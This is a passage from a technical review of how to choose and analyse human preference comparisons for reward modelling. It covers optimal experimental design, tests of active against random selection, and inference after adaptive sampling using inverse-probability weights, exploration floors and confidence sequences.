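where the semicolon separates the rows. Inverting it shows that the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At UltraFeedback's correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following, the factor would be about 1.66. A developer who drew pairs at random would need 66% more of them to learn each weight equally well. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3. A good design therefore deliberately breaks the correlation by including more conflicts than the data would supply by chance.

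### Choosing a whole set of comparisons

Information about several weights is a matrix, and there is no single way to rank matrices by size, so statisticians use several criteria, which are named by letters.

| Criterion | What the designer does | What this controls |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | Maximises the determinant of M | The volume of the region that plausibly contains all the weights |
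| A-optimality | Minimises the sum of the diagonal of M⁻¹ | The average variance of the weights |
| G-optimality | Minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward difference | The least certain prediction among the candidates |

D-optimality is the usual choice for human feedback. Shen and colleagues prefer it because it doesn't require inverting M or specifying which predictions matter. Unlike A-optimality, it also gives the same design whatever units the features are in.

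A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz connects two of the criteria. Let a design be a list of proportions π, so that comparison i receives a share π_i of the labels, and let V = Σ π_i z_i z_iᵀ. This leaves out the factor p(1 − p), as in ordinary linear regression. The theorem establishes that three statements are equivalent:

- π maximises the determinant of V.
- π minimises the largest value of z_iᵀV⁻¹z_i among the candidates.
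- That largest value equals d, the number of features.

The average of z_iᵀV⁻¹z_i, weighted by π, is always d, so the largest value is at least d. A designer who finds proportions that bring the largest value down to d can stop searching. The theorem also guarantees an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, or 55 for ten features, however many candidates there are.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how even sampling can do badly. In a simplified version, 399 of 400 candidate comparisons differ only in tone and the last one differs only in accuracy. If every comparison gets the same number of labels, one label in 400 carries information about accuracy. The D-optimal design gives half of the labels to the last comparison. The largest value of z_iᵀV⁻¹z_i falls from 400 to 2, the number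 of features, so the design is also G-optimal. With even sampling, it would take 200 times as many labels to learn the weight of accuracy equally well.

Whether half is a sensible share depends on what the developer wants to estimate. D-optimality gives the two weights equal importance, even if accuracy is at stake in only one conversation in 400. A developer who wanted the lowest average variance over the 400 comparisons would give the one involving accuracy about 5% of the labels, which is still 19 times its share under even sampling.

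### Why designers work in stages

The theorem applies directly to linear regression, where the best design depends only on the features. With comparisons, the best design also depends on p, which depends on the weights the developer wants to estimate.

Some designers ignore p(1 − p) and treat every comparison as equally close. This does little harm if no response can be far ahead of another. When the lead never exceeds 2, the factor stays between 0.105 and 0.25. When leads reach 5, it can fall below 0.007, and the design may use many labels on comparisons whose outcomes are almost certain.

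Others work in stages. They collect votes on a small and varied starting set, fit the weights, and use these to estimate p for every remaining candidate. Then they label the candidates that would add most to the determinant, fit the weights again and repeat. Scoring a candidate is quick, because adding it multiplies the determinant of M by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z.

The term zᵀM⁻¹z is the current variance of the predicted reward difference. A candidate comparison therefore scores highly when the two outputs seem closely matched and the data so far leave their reward difference uncertain. A drawback of working in stages is that the sampling becomes adaptive.

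### Algorithms for human feedback

Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem from single comparisons to lists. In their method, Dope, a rater ranks K answers to a question, and the designer represents each question by the feature differences between all pairs of its answers. The designer finds the D-optimal proportions over questions before collecting any rankings, then draws questions at random in those proportions. The analyst fits one set of weights to the rankings and uses it to rank the answers to every question, including questions that raters never saw.

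Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest squared prediction error over the lists shrinks at least as fast as d²/n, where n is the number of rankings. Their bound also includes a factor of K⁶, which may be far too pessimistic. They assume that the reward is linear in known features of limited size, and that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. They also tried a version that adapts to the votes, but it brought no measurable benefit with two answers per question.

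*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) introduces ODPO, a method in which the designer chooses all the pairs at the start and sends them out as one job. This is practical because raters rarely work one vote at a time. A standard optimisation routine finds a nearly optimal share of the votes for each pair.

Scheid and colleagues measure the shortfall in true reward between the response with the highest fitted reward and the best available response, taking the prompt where this shortfall is largest. With T votes, the expected shortfall is at most about 30(d + 2)/√T, times a slowly growing logarithmic term. They also prove that for any method, including one that adapts to every vote, there are cases where the shortfall is at least d·e⁻⁵/(4√T). Adapting to votes therefore cannot make the worst-case error shrink faster than 1/√T.

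These guarantees don't help a designer decide how many labels to buy. With 100 features, the upper bound falls below 1, half the largest possible shortfall, only after nearly 150 million votes. The guarantee also requires all candidates to be available at the start. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time, and the designer must choose a pair for each before seeing the next, an unlucky sequence can make any method fail.

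Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose raters as well as pairs in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater has a consistency β for each type of question and picks the better response with probability p = σ(βθᵀz). A rater with a β of zero votes at random, while one with a very high β almost always picks the response with the higher reward. One vote carries information β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. At each stage, the algorithm selects the pair and rater that increase the determinant the most.

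A less consistent rater can provide more information than the most consistent one. If one response leads by 2, a rater with a β of 4 will pick it more than 99.9% of the time. Their vote confirms which response is better but gives little information about the size of the lead. By the formula, a rater with a β of 1.2 provides about 20 times as much information. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should not send every legal question to lawyers. But this assumes that less consistent raters apply the same standards as lawyers, with more random error. If lay people systematically miss legal mistakes, their votes will mislead the developer even when the formula gives a high value for their information.

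Liu and colleagues prove that the determinant of their estimates' covariance matrix approaches its smallest possible value as votes accumulate, provided the reward is linear and the values of β are known. In their simulation with five features, 1,000 votes and randomly assigned raters, the determinant was 11 times as large under a design that ignored p(1 − p) as under one that used it. Because the determinant combines five variances, the design that ignored p(1 − p) would need about 1.6 times as many votes to match the one that used it. Random pairs would need about 5.4 times as many.

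All of these methods pick from a list of candidates, but a designer can't list every run that a robot or a program learning a game could produce. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) therefore combines design with random exploration. Its algorithm estimates the reward from the votes so far, then draws a random set of weights near the estimate, with more variation where the data are thin. It trains a policy, a rule for how to act, to do well under those weights, and asks a person to compare a run of this policy with a run of the previous one. An improved version first collects many pairs of runs, then uses optimal design to choose which pairs people see.

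The algorithm uses random weights to produce varied behaviour with little computation, not to address confounding. Searching all possible policies for the most informative pair would take too much computation. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over T rounds of the basic algorithm grows no faster than √(κd³T), apart from logarithmic terms, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a Bradley–Terry model, a linear reward and a training method that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any given weights.

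### Active against random selection

The algorithms all have mathematical guarantees, but only for fixed features and a linear reward. When a developer trains a whole neural network, its features change with every round of votes, and the information matrix is only a local approximation. Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 review of RLHF that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are. Researchers need experiments to find out whether active selection saves labels in practice.

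Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets. They reduced each question and answer to a few numbers, fitted a model to the existing preferences, and used that model to simulate new votes. On the Anthropic data, which has two answers per question, Dope needed 300 votes to reach the accuracy that random selection and two other methods reached with 1,000. On the other dataset, which has five answers per question, Dope needed 150 rankings and the next-best method needed 500. In a fully synthetic test, Dope needed 60 instead of 100. These are large reductions, but in each case the votes came from the model that Dope assumes, and the fitted rewards had only 36 or 100 features.

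Shen and colleagues came closer to real reward modelling. They used responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained a small neural network on numerical summaries of the text. In each round they drew 500 prompts, chose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons, had an existing reward model label them in place of people, and retrained the network. They compared eight selection rules, including random choice, by how well the network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt. D-optimality, applied to the network's last layer, gave the best and most stable results, and did particularly well with small batches and frequent retraining. They present these gains as learning curves and do not give an overall figure for labels saved.

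One of the rival rules was entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to 50%. It ignores feature differences, so it may choose pairs of nearly identical responses. Its results improved most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, perhaps because such responses differ more. But human raters would probably struggle to choose between a good recipe and a good poem, a difficulty that simulated raters don't have.

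The largest of these experiments is by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated responses to the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts with 30 open models and had a large language model judge the selected pairs. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once as a reward model and once as a chatbot. The scores below are gains over the untrained starting model. Differences smaller than 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for chatbots could be due to chance.

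| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Greatest uncertainty about who wins (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two responses that might each be the best (DTS) | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| A large model against a small one, with no judging (DeltaQwen) | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Active selection can do better or worse than random selection, depending on the rule. The DTS rule comes from research on finding the best option quickly. It tends to pair two strong answers, which is useful for finding a winner but less useful for learning what makes answers good. For reward models, DeltaUCB beat random selection by three times the margin of error. Using a rule of this type, Melikidze and colleagues trained a better chatbot with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than with 60,000 random ones.

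The last row is a reason for caution about that saving. DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot without using any judgments, by assuming that the larger model's answer is better. A chatbot can evidently improve a lot by imitating strong answers and avoiding weak ones, whatever people prefer. The reward-model scores are better evidence about learning from judgments, and active selection had a smaller advantage there, needing about 40,000 pairs to match the complete original dataset.

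*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active selection rule in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons of its own responses without a separate reward model. The rule first picked the prompts where the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in estimated reward. In tests with four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, the rule did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

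The active rule did help prevent failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model, to be harmless, random selection sometimes made it much worse at general tasks. With one of the judges, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection, with very large variation between runs, but barely changed under active selection. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which did not use D-optimality, so their result is stronger evidence against that rule than against optimal design.

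Very few of these experiments used labels from people. Liu and colleagues used people's scores from the PRISM dataset. They trained a linear reward on 3,072 features from Gemma-7B with 5,000 labels, then used it to pick the best of two to four responses to each question. Compared with random choice, choosing both pairs and raters raised the average human score of the picked responses by 0.5 to 1.0 points out of 100. Choosing only the pairs lowered it by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the benefit in this test depended on selecting raters. Liu and colleagues describe each vote as following their model of raters, and it is unclear whether the algorithm received people's actual verdicts or simulated ones.

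A clearer test with human labels comes from outside language modelling. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models for simulated control tasks, mostly with artificial labels, then repeated the exercise with labels from crowd workers. With the crowd workers' labels, none of the active methods beat its own random version, and none of the reward models predicted the labels well.

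| Study | Size of model | Source and number of labels | Active compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Linear, 36 or 100 features | Simulated, up to 1,000 | Equal accuracy with 30% to 60% of the labels its closest rivals needed |
| Shen and colleagues | Small network, text from 2B to 8B models | Reward model, 125 to 1,000 per round | Better and more stable |
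| Melikidze and colleagues | 8B | AI judge, about 60,000 | From 0.054 worse to 0.061 better as a reward model |
| Oh and colleagues | 1.7B to 7B | AI judges, pools of 10,000 examples | No consistent gain in win rate |
| Liu and colleagues | Linear, features from a 7B model | Based on human scores, 5,000 | Up to 1.0 point better with raters chosen too, up to 0.8 worse without |
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Control tasks | Crowd workers | No gain |

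The largest savings occurred when votes were simulated with the same formula that the designer had assumed. Results with human labels are poor, but two experiments are too few to show that active selection fails with people. The crowd workers' labels may have been too noisy for any method to work well. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes another active method, also predicts that different methods will perform about equally on very noisy datasets.

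The benefit of choosing comparisons also depends on the candidates. Mukherjee and colleagues note that random selection is known to be competitive when the features already cover the range of possibilities fairly evenly. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that their null result may have arisen because a model's own samples were already varied and relevant enough. A developer can check this before buying any labels by computing the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z under even sampling and dividing it by the number of features. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, this ratio is the largest factor by which an optimal design could reduce the worst-case variance, ignoring differences in p. The ratio was 200 in the example of 400 comparisons, but if it is 1.5, an elaborate algorithm can improve little on even sampling.

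Whether selecting comparisons saves money also depends on the price of a label. An AI judge can label thousands of pairs cheaply, so a twentyfold increase in computing time may well cost more than it saves. If each comparison takes a doctor half an hour, the same increase costs little relative to the doctor's time. Selection can also be fast. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, choosing 1,000 comparisons took about 17 minutes one at a time and 28 seconds in batches of 50.

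### Are uncertain comparisons merely ambiguous?

A common objection to active sampling is that a reward model is often uncertain about a pair because people are too. An algorithm that selects uncertain pairs might then spend the budget on comparisons without a clear answer. Melikidze and colleagues argue along these lines that pairs with a large gap in quality provide a cleaner signal than pairs of similarly good answers.

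Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair, so they argue for collecting more labels on close contests. Suppose the estimated lead is between 1 and 5 in one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.5 in another. The first estimate is less precise, but the developer already knows which output wins. D- and G-optimality depend only on the width of such intervals. Zhao and Jun instead divide the width by the size of the lead, which gives close contests more weight.

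Their approach requires every pair to have a real winner. The number of votes needed to identify the winner scales with one over the square of the lead, so a lead of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many votes as a lead of 1. No number of votes would settle an exact tie. It's doubtful that these votes are worth collecting, because a reward model that picks the wrong one of two almost equally good responses does little harm. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should capture fine distinctions and not just identify the best response. This part of the disagreement is about which quantity to estimate, so more data on raters won't resolve it.

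Another reply is that the objection applies to entropy sampling but not to D-optimality. Suppose 1,000 people have voted on a pair and split evenly. Entropy sampling still ranks the pair at the top, because the predicted win probability is still 50%. But its D-optimality score, p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, has fallen to about 0.001 or less, because the developer now knows that the pair is even. The first few votes were still useful if the responses differed in important ways. For example, an even split between a truthful answer and an obedient one shows how people weigh the two qualities.

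Careless voting increases the advantage of evenly matched pairs over clear-cut ones. Suppose that one vote in five is a coin flip and the analyst allows for this. The information in an even contest falls from 0.25 to 0.16. In a contest that the better response would otherwise win 90% of the time, it falls from 0.09 to 0.035, because a few random votes for the weaker response obscure how far behind it is. The even contest is then more than four times as informative as the lopsided one, compared with 2.8 times without careless votes.

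Simulations partly support choosing the most informative comparisons. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) studied how to rank items such as school essays from pairwise judgments. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave the most accurate rankings when noise was low to moderate. When noise was highest, a rule designed to spread the items' estimated scores further apart did better. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the judgments with random choices had little effect on the ranking.

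The objection is hardest to answer if people judge close contests by different standards than other contests. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is more accurate may pick the longer one or the one with neater formatting. An algorithm that concentrates on close contests would collect many such votes, and the reward model would overestimate how much people care about length in general. The information matrix would not reveal the problem, because its calculation assumes the same weights apply to every pair.

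## The case for adapting the sample and reweighting it

Designers who choose informative comparisons in stages use early votes to decide which comparisons to collect next. A public site may do the same to stop showing visitors a model that nearly everyone dislikes. But the votes then no longer behave like a random sample, so ordinary averages and confidence intervals can be wrong.

Supporters of adaptive sampling reweight the votes by their recorded selection probabilities. They also give every pair a minimum selection probability above zero, called an exploration floor.

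Most of the theory comes from research on bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and favour those that have done well. Thompson sampling, one of the best known, selects each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. In a feedback study, an option can be a single model that users approve or reject, or a pair of models that users choose between.

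### Why the ordinary average is too low

Suppose users approve of each of two models, A and B, half the time. Users cast one vote on each model, then a third vote on whichever model is ahead, or on one chosen by a coin flip if they are tied. The analyst then averages the votes on A.

| First two votes | Who gets the third vote | A's expected average |
|---|---|---|
| Only A approved | A | 0.75 |
| Only B approved | B | 0 |
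| Both approved | Coin flip | 0.875 |
| Neither approved | Coin flip | 0.125 |

The four cases are equally likely, so A and B each have an expected average of 0.4375 instead of 0.5. If A's average starts too high, A gets another vote, which tends to pull the average back towards the true value, but if it starts too low, A often gets no further vote and the average stays too low.

The bias remains a problem in large studies. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with two identical options. The experiment splits the first half of the trials evenly between them, then gives 90% of the rest to the option with the higher average. The final average for either option is too low by about 0.18 of its standard deviation, whether the study has ten thousand trials or a million, because more data shrink the bias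 and the random error at the same rate.

### Restoring the correct mean

Now the model in the lead gets the third vote with probability 0.9, and the other model gets it with probability 0.1. For A, the analyst uses inverse probability weighting, dividing the third vote by the probability that A would receive it, or counting it as zero if B received it. The analyst then adds A's first vote and divides the sum by two.

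| First two votes | A's chance of the third vote | Weight of that vote | Plain average, expected | Weighted estimate, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A approved | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| Only B approved | 0.1 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Both approved | 0.5 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Neither approved | 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Mean | | | 0.45 | 0.5 |

In the second row, A has a one in ten chance of getting the third vote, and half of those votes would be approvals worth 10 each. The third vote therefore adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, as much as in the other rows, and the mean returns to 0.5.

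If the third vote always went to the leading model, A's probability of getting it in the second row would be zero. With no third vote for A to weight, the expected estimate in that row would be 0 instead of 0.25, and the overall mean would fall back to 0.4375. The exploration floor prevents this by keeping A's probability above zero.

The analyst must divide by two, the number of opportunities A had, not by the total weight of the votes A received. Dividing by the total weight gives a mean of 0.452, hardly better than the plain average, though the difference shrinks as votes accumulate.

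In so small a sample, correcting the mean raises the mean squared error of the estimate to 0.47, compared with 0.19 for the plain average. If A starts with a rejection and then wins an unlikely third vote, the weighted estimate of its approval rate is 500%. An analyst with only three votes would do better to accept the bias.

### Conditioning on the history

Hadad and colleagues prove that the correction works for any number of rounds and any adaptive rule, provided no selection probability is zero. Let H be everything observed before round t. Let e be the probability, given H, that user t sees a particular option, and let Y be the vote this user would give that option. The option's score for the round is Y/e if the user sees it and 0 otherwise. Let Q be the option's true approval or win rate.

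1. Hold H fixed. The algorithm calculates e from H, so e is now a known number.
2. A random draw decides whether the user sees the option, and the draw doesn't depend on how this user would vote. The expected score, given H, is therefore e × E[Y | H]/e = E[Y | H].
3. If each new user comes from the same population, independently of the earlier ones, E[Y | H] equals Q.
4. Since the expected score is Q after every possible history, it is also Q when averaged over all histories.
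5. The estimate is the sum of the scores divided by the number of rounds, T. Because T is fixed in advance, the expected estimate is Q.

Mathematicians call the errors, each score minus Q, a martingale difference sequence because the next error averages zero whatever has happened so far. The plain average fails at step 5 because it divides by the number of times users saw the option, and that number depends on the votes. An option with a selection probability of zero fails at step 2.

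Hadad and colleagues reduce the variance by adding a prediction, m, much as the doubly robust method of Lin and colleagues does. The score becomes m + (Y − m)/e when the user sees the option and m otherwise. The expected score is still Q as long as m comes only from earlier votes. For an option with a true rate of 50% and a selection probability of 10%, a good prediction lowers the variance of each score from 4.75 to 2.5.

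### Unbiased estimates with unreliable intervals

Analysts usually report a 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Interval coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value, should then be 95%. This calculation relies on the estimate following a bell curve whose width the analyst can work out, but adaptive sampling can make that width vary by chance from study to study.

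Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, explain this with two equally good options. After a brief trial phase, the one ahead by chance gets most of the remaining traffic. Suppose both options are models with 50% approval, 10,000 votes follow, and the early leader has a 90% chance of being the model rated in each vote. The inverse-weighted estimate for model A has a standard error of 0.55 percentage points if A took the early lead and 2.18 if it did not. Over many studies, the estimates form a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one. An analyst who used the overall standard deviation, about 1.59 points, would get intervals that contain A's true approval rate almost always when A leads early but only 85% of the time when it trails, or 92% of the time overall.

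If the trial phase is short, an analyst can instead estimate the variance from the data and see which case applies. But if the trial phase takes up half of the study, the votes that determine the later probabilities also make up much of the final estimate. An unlucky start then makes the estimate lower and less precise. Bibaut and Kallus show that even the plain average, divided by its estimated standard error, no longer follows a bell curve.

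Ties cause the most trouble because they make the variance hard to predict. If A is clearly better than B, A gets most of the traffic in nearly every repetition of the study, so the variance is predictable. If the two are equal, the algorithm may settle on either one by chance or keep switching between them. Hadad and colleagues note that this problem persists even when every selection probability stays above a positive minimum. Such a minimum is therefore enough for an unbiased estimate but not for a valid confidence interval. This matters when ranking language models, because people are often most interested in models that are nearly tied.

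### Softer weights

Hadad and colleagues propose giving less influence to rounds in which the option was unlikely to appear. They multiply each score by an evaluation weight h and divide the total by the sum of the weights. In the simplest version, h is proportional to √e. The variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1/e, so the variance of a weighted score is roughly proportional to h²/e, which is the same in every round whatever the algorithm did.

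A vote therefore counts in proportion to 1/√e instead of 1/e, so at a selection probability of 1% it counts ten times instead of a hundred. Suppose a model with 50% approval has a 50% chance of selection in each of the first 500 rounds and a 10% chance in each of the next 500. With a good prediction, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points with full weights and 3.1 with square-root weights, compared with 2.9 for the plain average. Square-root weights reintroduce a small bias because the analyst divides by a sum that depends on past votes, but this bias vanishes in large samples.

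The method requires that the analyst know the selection probabilities, that the users come from a stable population, and that the study end at a point fixed in advance. The floor may fall over time, but no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1. If it fell as 1/t, an option stuck at the floor would collect only about 12 votes in 100,000 rounds, too few for any weighting to make its estimate precise.

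Hadad and colleagues tested the method with three options, using Thompson sampling with a probability floor of t^(−0.7)/3. They ran it in settings where the gaps in quality between the options were absent, small or large. Intervals from the softened weights contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals around the plain average contained it far too rarely when the gaps were small or absent. Estimates with full weights were unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. When the gaps were large, the worst option received only about 50 of 100,000 observations, and the softened estimates still roughly followed a bell curve.

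### Weighted Bradley–Terry scores

These results cover averages and differences between averages, but a ranking or a reward model needs scores. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the approach to M-estimators, which are estimates that maximise or minimise a sum over the data. Least squares is one example. Another is logistic regression, of which the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. The analyst minimises the usual loss with a weight on each vote,

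−Σ W_t log σ(s_winner − s_loser), where W_t = √(π*/π_t).

Here π_t is the recorded probability of selecting the pair, and π* is the probability of selecting it under a reference scheme chosen before the study, such as even selection. As before, the square root keeps each vote's contribution to the variance from depending on earlier votes, because that contribution is proportional to W_t² × π_t, which equals π*.

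Square-root weights do not fully correct for unequal exposure, but they don't need to if the Bradley–Terry model is right. Votes on every pair are then consistent, on average, with the same set of scores, so analysts can count some pairs more heavily than others without biasing the estimated scores. If the model is wrong, different pairs imply different scores, and the best-fitting scores depend on how much each pair counts. Bibaut and Kallus say analysts should use full weights in that case. Sargent and colleagues use a similar method to rank language models, and their intervals remain valid even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

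Zhang, Janson and Murphy also require selection probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic model in which two actions were equally good. Thompson sampling chose between the actions, with probabilities kept between 5% and 95%. Over 5,000 repetitions, 90% confidence regions from unweighted logistic regression fell well short of 90% coverage, and larger samples did not help. Square-root weights made coverage reliable, with regions of comparable size. The analysts' model was correct in every run, so the simulation shows that the weights handle adaptivity but does not test them with a faulty preference model.

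### Intervals that hold at every moment

None of these weighted intervals accounts for a study that stops when the results look convincing. People who run leaderboards look at the results constantly and may collect more votes when two models are close. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the guarantee holds whenever the study stops.

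Bibaut and Kallus point out that a confidence sequence also remains valid under adaptive selection. The votes on any one option, taken in the order they arrive, are ordinary random draws from the population's opinions of that option, and the algorithm influences only how many there are. Because a confidence sequence is valid at every number of votes, it is valid at whatever number the algorithm produces. The analyst doesn't need selection probabilities, so this approach works even when the algorithm is deterministic.

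It requires some prior knowledge, such as limits on the possible outcomes, which are already known when people vote between two answers. The main drawback is that the confidence sequences can be wide. In simulations by Hadad and colleagues, sequences around the plain average were often wide and contained the truth more often than they needed to. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports the same problem with the Mixture Adaptive Design, which gives valid sequences for every option. The paper adjusts for participants' characteristics to narrow them.

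A simulation in Khosravi and Huo (2026), *Rank Confidence Sequences*, shows how much repeated checking can raise the error rate of standard methods. Six equally accurate models answered 2,000 questions, and an analyst checked the ranking 200 times during the run. Standard methods designed for a 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% of runs with one statistical test and 51% with another. With a single planned check, the figures were 3.3% and 3.6%. The always-valid method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs, counting all 200 checks.

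Khosravi and Huo imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each question that one model will outscore another. The gambler's wealth measures the evidence that the first model is better. If that model isn't better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method requires every model to answer the same questions in random order, so it doesn't cover adaptively chosen pairs of models. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) builds a similar test for such pairs.

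Bibaut and Kallus describe another approach, which is to work out the estimate's actual distribution instead of assuming a bell curve. Because the analyst knows the selection algorithm, they can simulate the study thousands of times under assumed approval rates and treat rates that rarely produce results like the observed ones as implausible. With two models, the analyst can try a fine grid of possible rates, but with 100 models, even ten values per model would give 10^100 combinations. Simulating the study only at the estimated rates takes less computation.

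### Asking people where predictions are weak

The algorithms in the last section chose informative comparisons to fit a reward, without correcting for that choice. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine selective labelling with a correction so that the resulting intervals are valid. The analyst has n unlabelled items and a model that predicts their labels, and can afford to label only some. For instance, the items could be comparisons between two chatbots, with another language model guessing the human verdict. If f_i is the prediction for item i, Y_i the human label and π_i the probability of requesting it, the estimate of the average label is

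(1/n) Σ [f_i + (Y_i − f_i)ξ_i/π_i],

where ξ_i is 1 if a person labels the item and 0 if not. As before, the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. Its variance is

(1/n) {Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)²(1/π − 1)]}.

The second term is large when the prediction is wrong and a human label was unlikely. Zrnic and Candès show that the best rule makes π proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error.

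Suppose we have 10,000 comparisons between two equally popular chatbots and a budget of 1,000 human votes. An AI judge predicts the human vote with 95% accuracy for half of the comparisons and 65% for the other half. The formula gives these standard errors for the estimated win rate.

| How the developer chooses what people label | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the AI judge | 1.58 |
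| At random, using its predictions | 1.43 |
| More often where it errs more | 1.31 |
| The same, with half the votes at random | 1.34 |
| More often where it errs less, by mistake | 1.85 |
| The same, with half the votes at random | 1.59 |

All six estimates are unbiased. A developer who misjudges where the AI judge errs does worse than one who ignores it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns of this danger because a model's uncertainty is hard to measure. Choosing half the votes at random removes most of the extra error and gives up little of the gain when the developer is right.

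Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, to estimate the share of people who approved of each candidate's messaging. A model predicted each person's answer from their age, education, party and other background details. The confidence intervals met the target coverage of 90%. For approval of Joe Biden's messaging, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a conventional survey to reach the same precision, but only about 25% fewer than random selection combined with the same predictions. Most of the reduction therefore came from the predictions. Choosing whom to ask made more difference in census data on age and income, where the method needed over 60% fewer answers than random selection.

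The method can also update its predictions as labels arrive. Each term of the estimate uses only predictions and probabilities fixed before its label is collected, so the argument about fair games still applies. When the survey model started with only ten labelled people, retraining it after every 100 new answers saved about 30% compared with random selection for the Biden question. Without retraining, active selection could do worse than random. These intervals require the predictions and selection rule to stabilize as the study goes on, so they don't cover an algorithm that never stabilizes.

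### How high the floor should be

A floor has to be much higher than zero to be useful. Even with a good prediction, each fully weighted score has a variance of about Var(Y)/e, where e is the option's selection probability. An option selected 1% of the time therefore needs 50 times as many rounds as one selected 50% of the time to reach the same precision. But a higher floor uses more votes on comparisons predicted to be uninformative, and shows more users answers they are predicted to dislike.

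Zrnic and Candès set the floor by mixing the algorithm's choice with even selection, giving each half the weight by default when they have no earlier data for tuning the mixture. No item's probability can then fall below half of what it would be under even selection, so no vote can count more than twice as much as it would there. This rule also makes sense for a large ranking. With the 5,356 possible pairs on compar:IA, even selection would give each pair a probability of 0.019%, so a floor of 5% per pair would be impossible. The half-and-half mixture would set the floor at 0.009% per pair, which gives the same twofold limit on how much a vote can count.

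A lower floor may be enough if the developer cares only about the best options. Hadad and colleagues use a floor that falls over time, reaching about 0.01% after 100,000 rounds. Their method can still give valid, though wide, intervals for poor options. They accept that the floor makes the algorithm try poor options more often than the most efficient bandit algorithms would.

### When unweighted estimates are good enough

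Analysts often ignore adaptive selection, and it is hard to say how often this misleads them. In *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, Song, Williams and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research and biostatistics. Where each measure was relevant, 23 of 32 studies checked how often a method found a nonexistent difference, but only 8 of 35 measured bias and 5 of 12 measured how often intervals contained the true value.

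An ordinary confidence interval can be accurate even when the average it is built around is biased. In the two-stage experiment with identical options, an ordinary 95% interval for one option contains the truth 95% of the time in large samples. The average's errors are not bell-shaped, so the interval misses more often on one side and less often on the other, but these differences almost exactly cancel. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) compares five ways of allocating participants to treatments, most of them adaptive, without correcting for adaptivity. In every setting it simulated, the lowest coverage of ordinary intervals was between 94% and 96%.

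Recent theory explains many such results with a condition called stability, which Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. An algorithm is stable if each option would receive nearly the same number of votes whenever the study was repeated, and this number grows without limit. Formally, there is a fixed sequence N*_T for each option such that

N_T/N*_T → 1 and N*_T → ∞,

where N_T is the number of votes the option has after T rounds. Ordinary averages and intervals are then valid in large samples, even without recorded probabilities.

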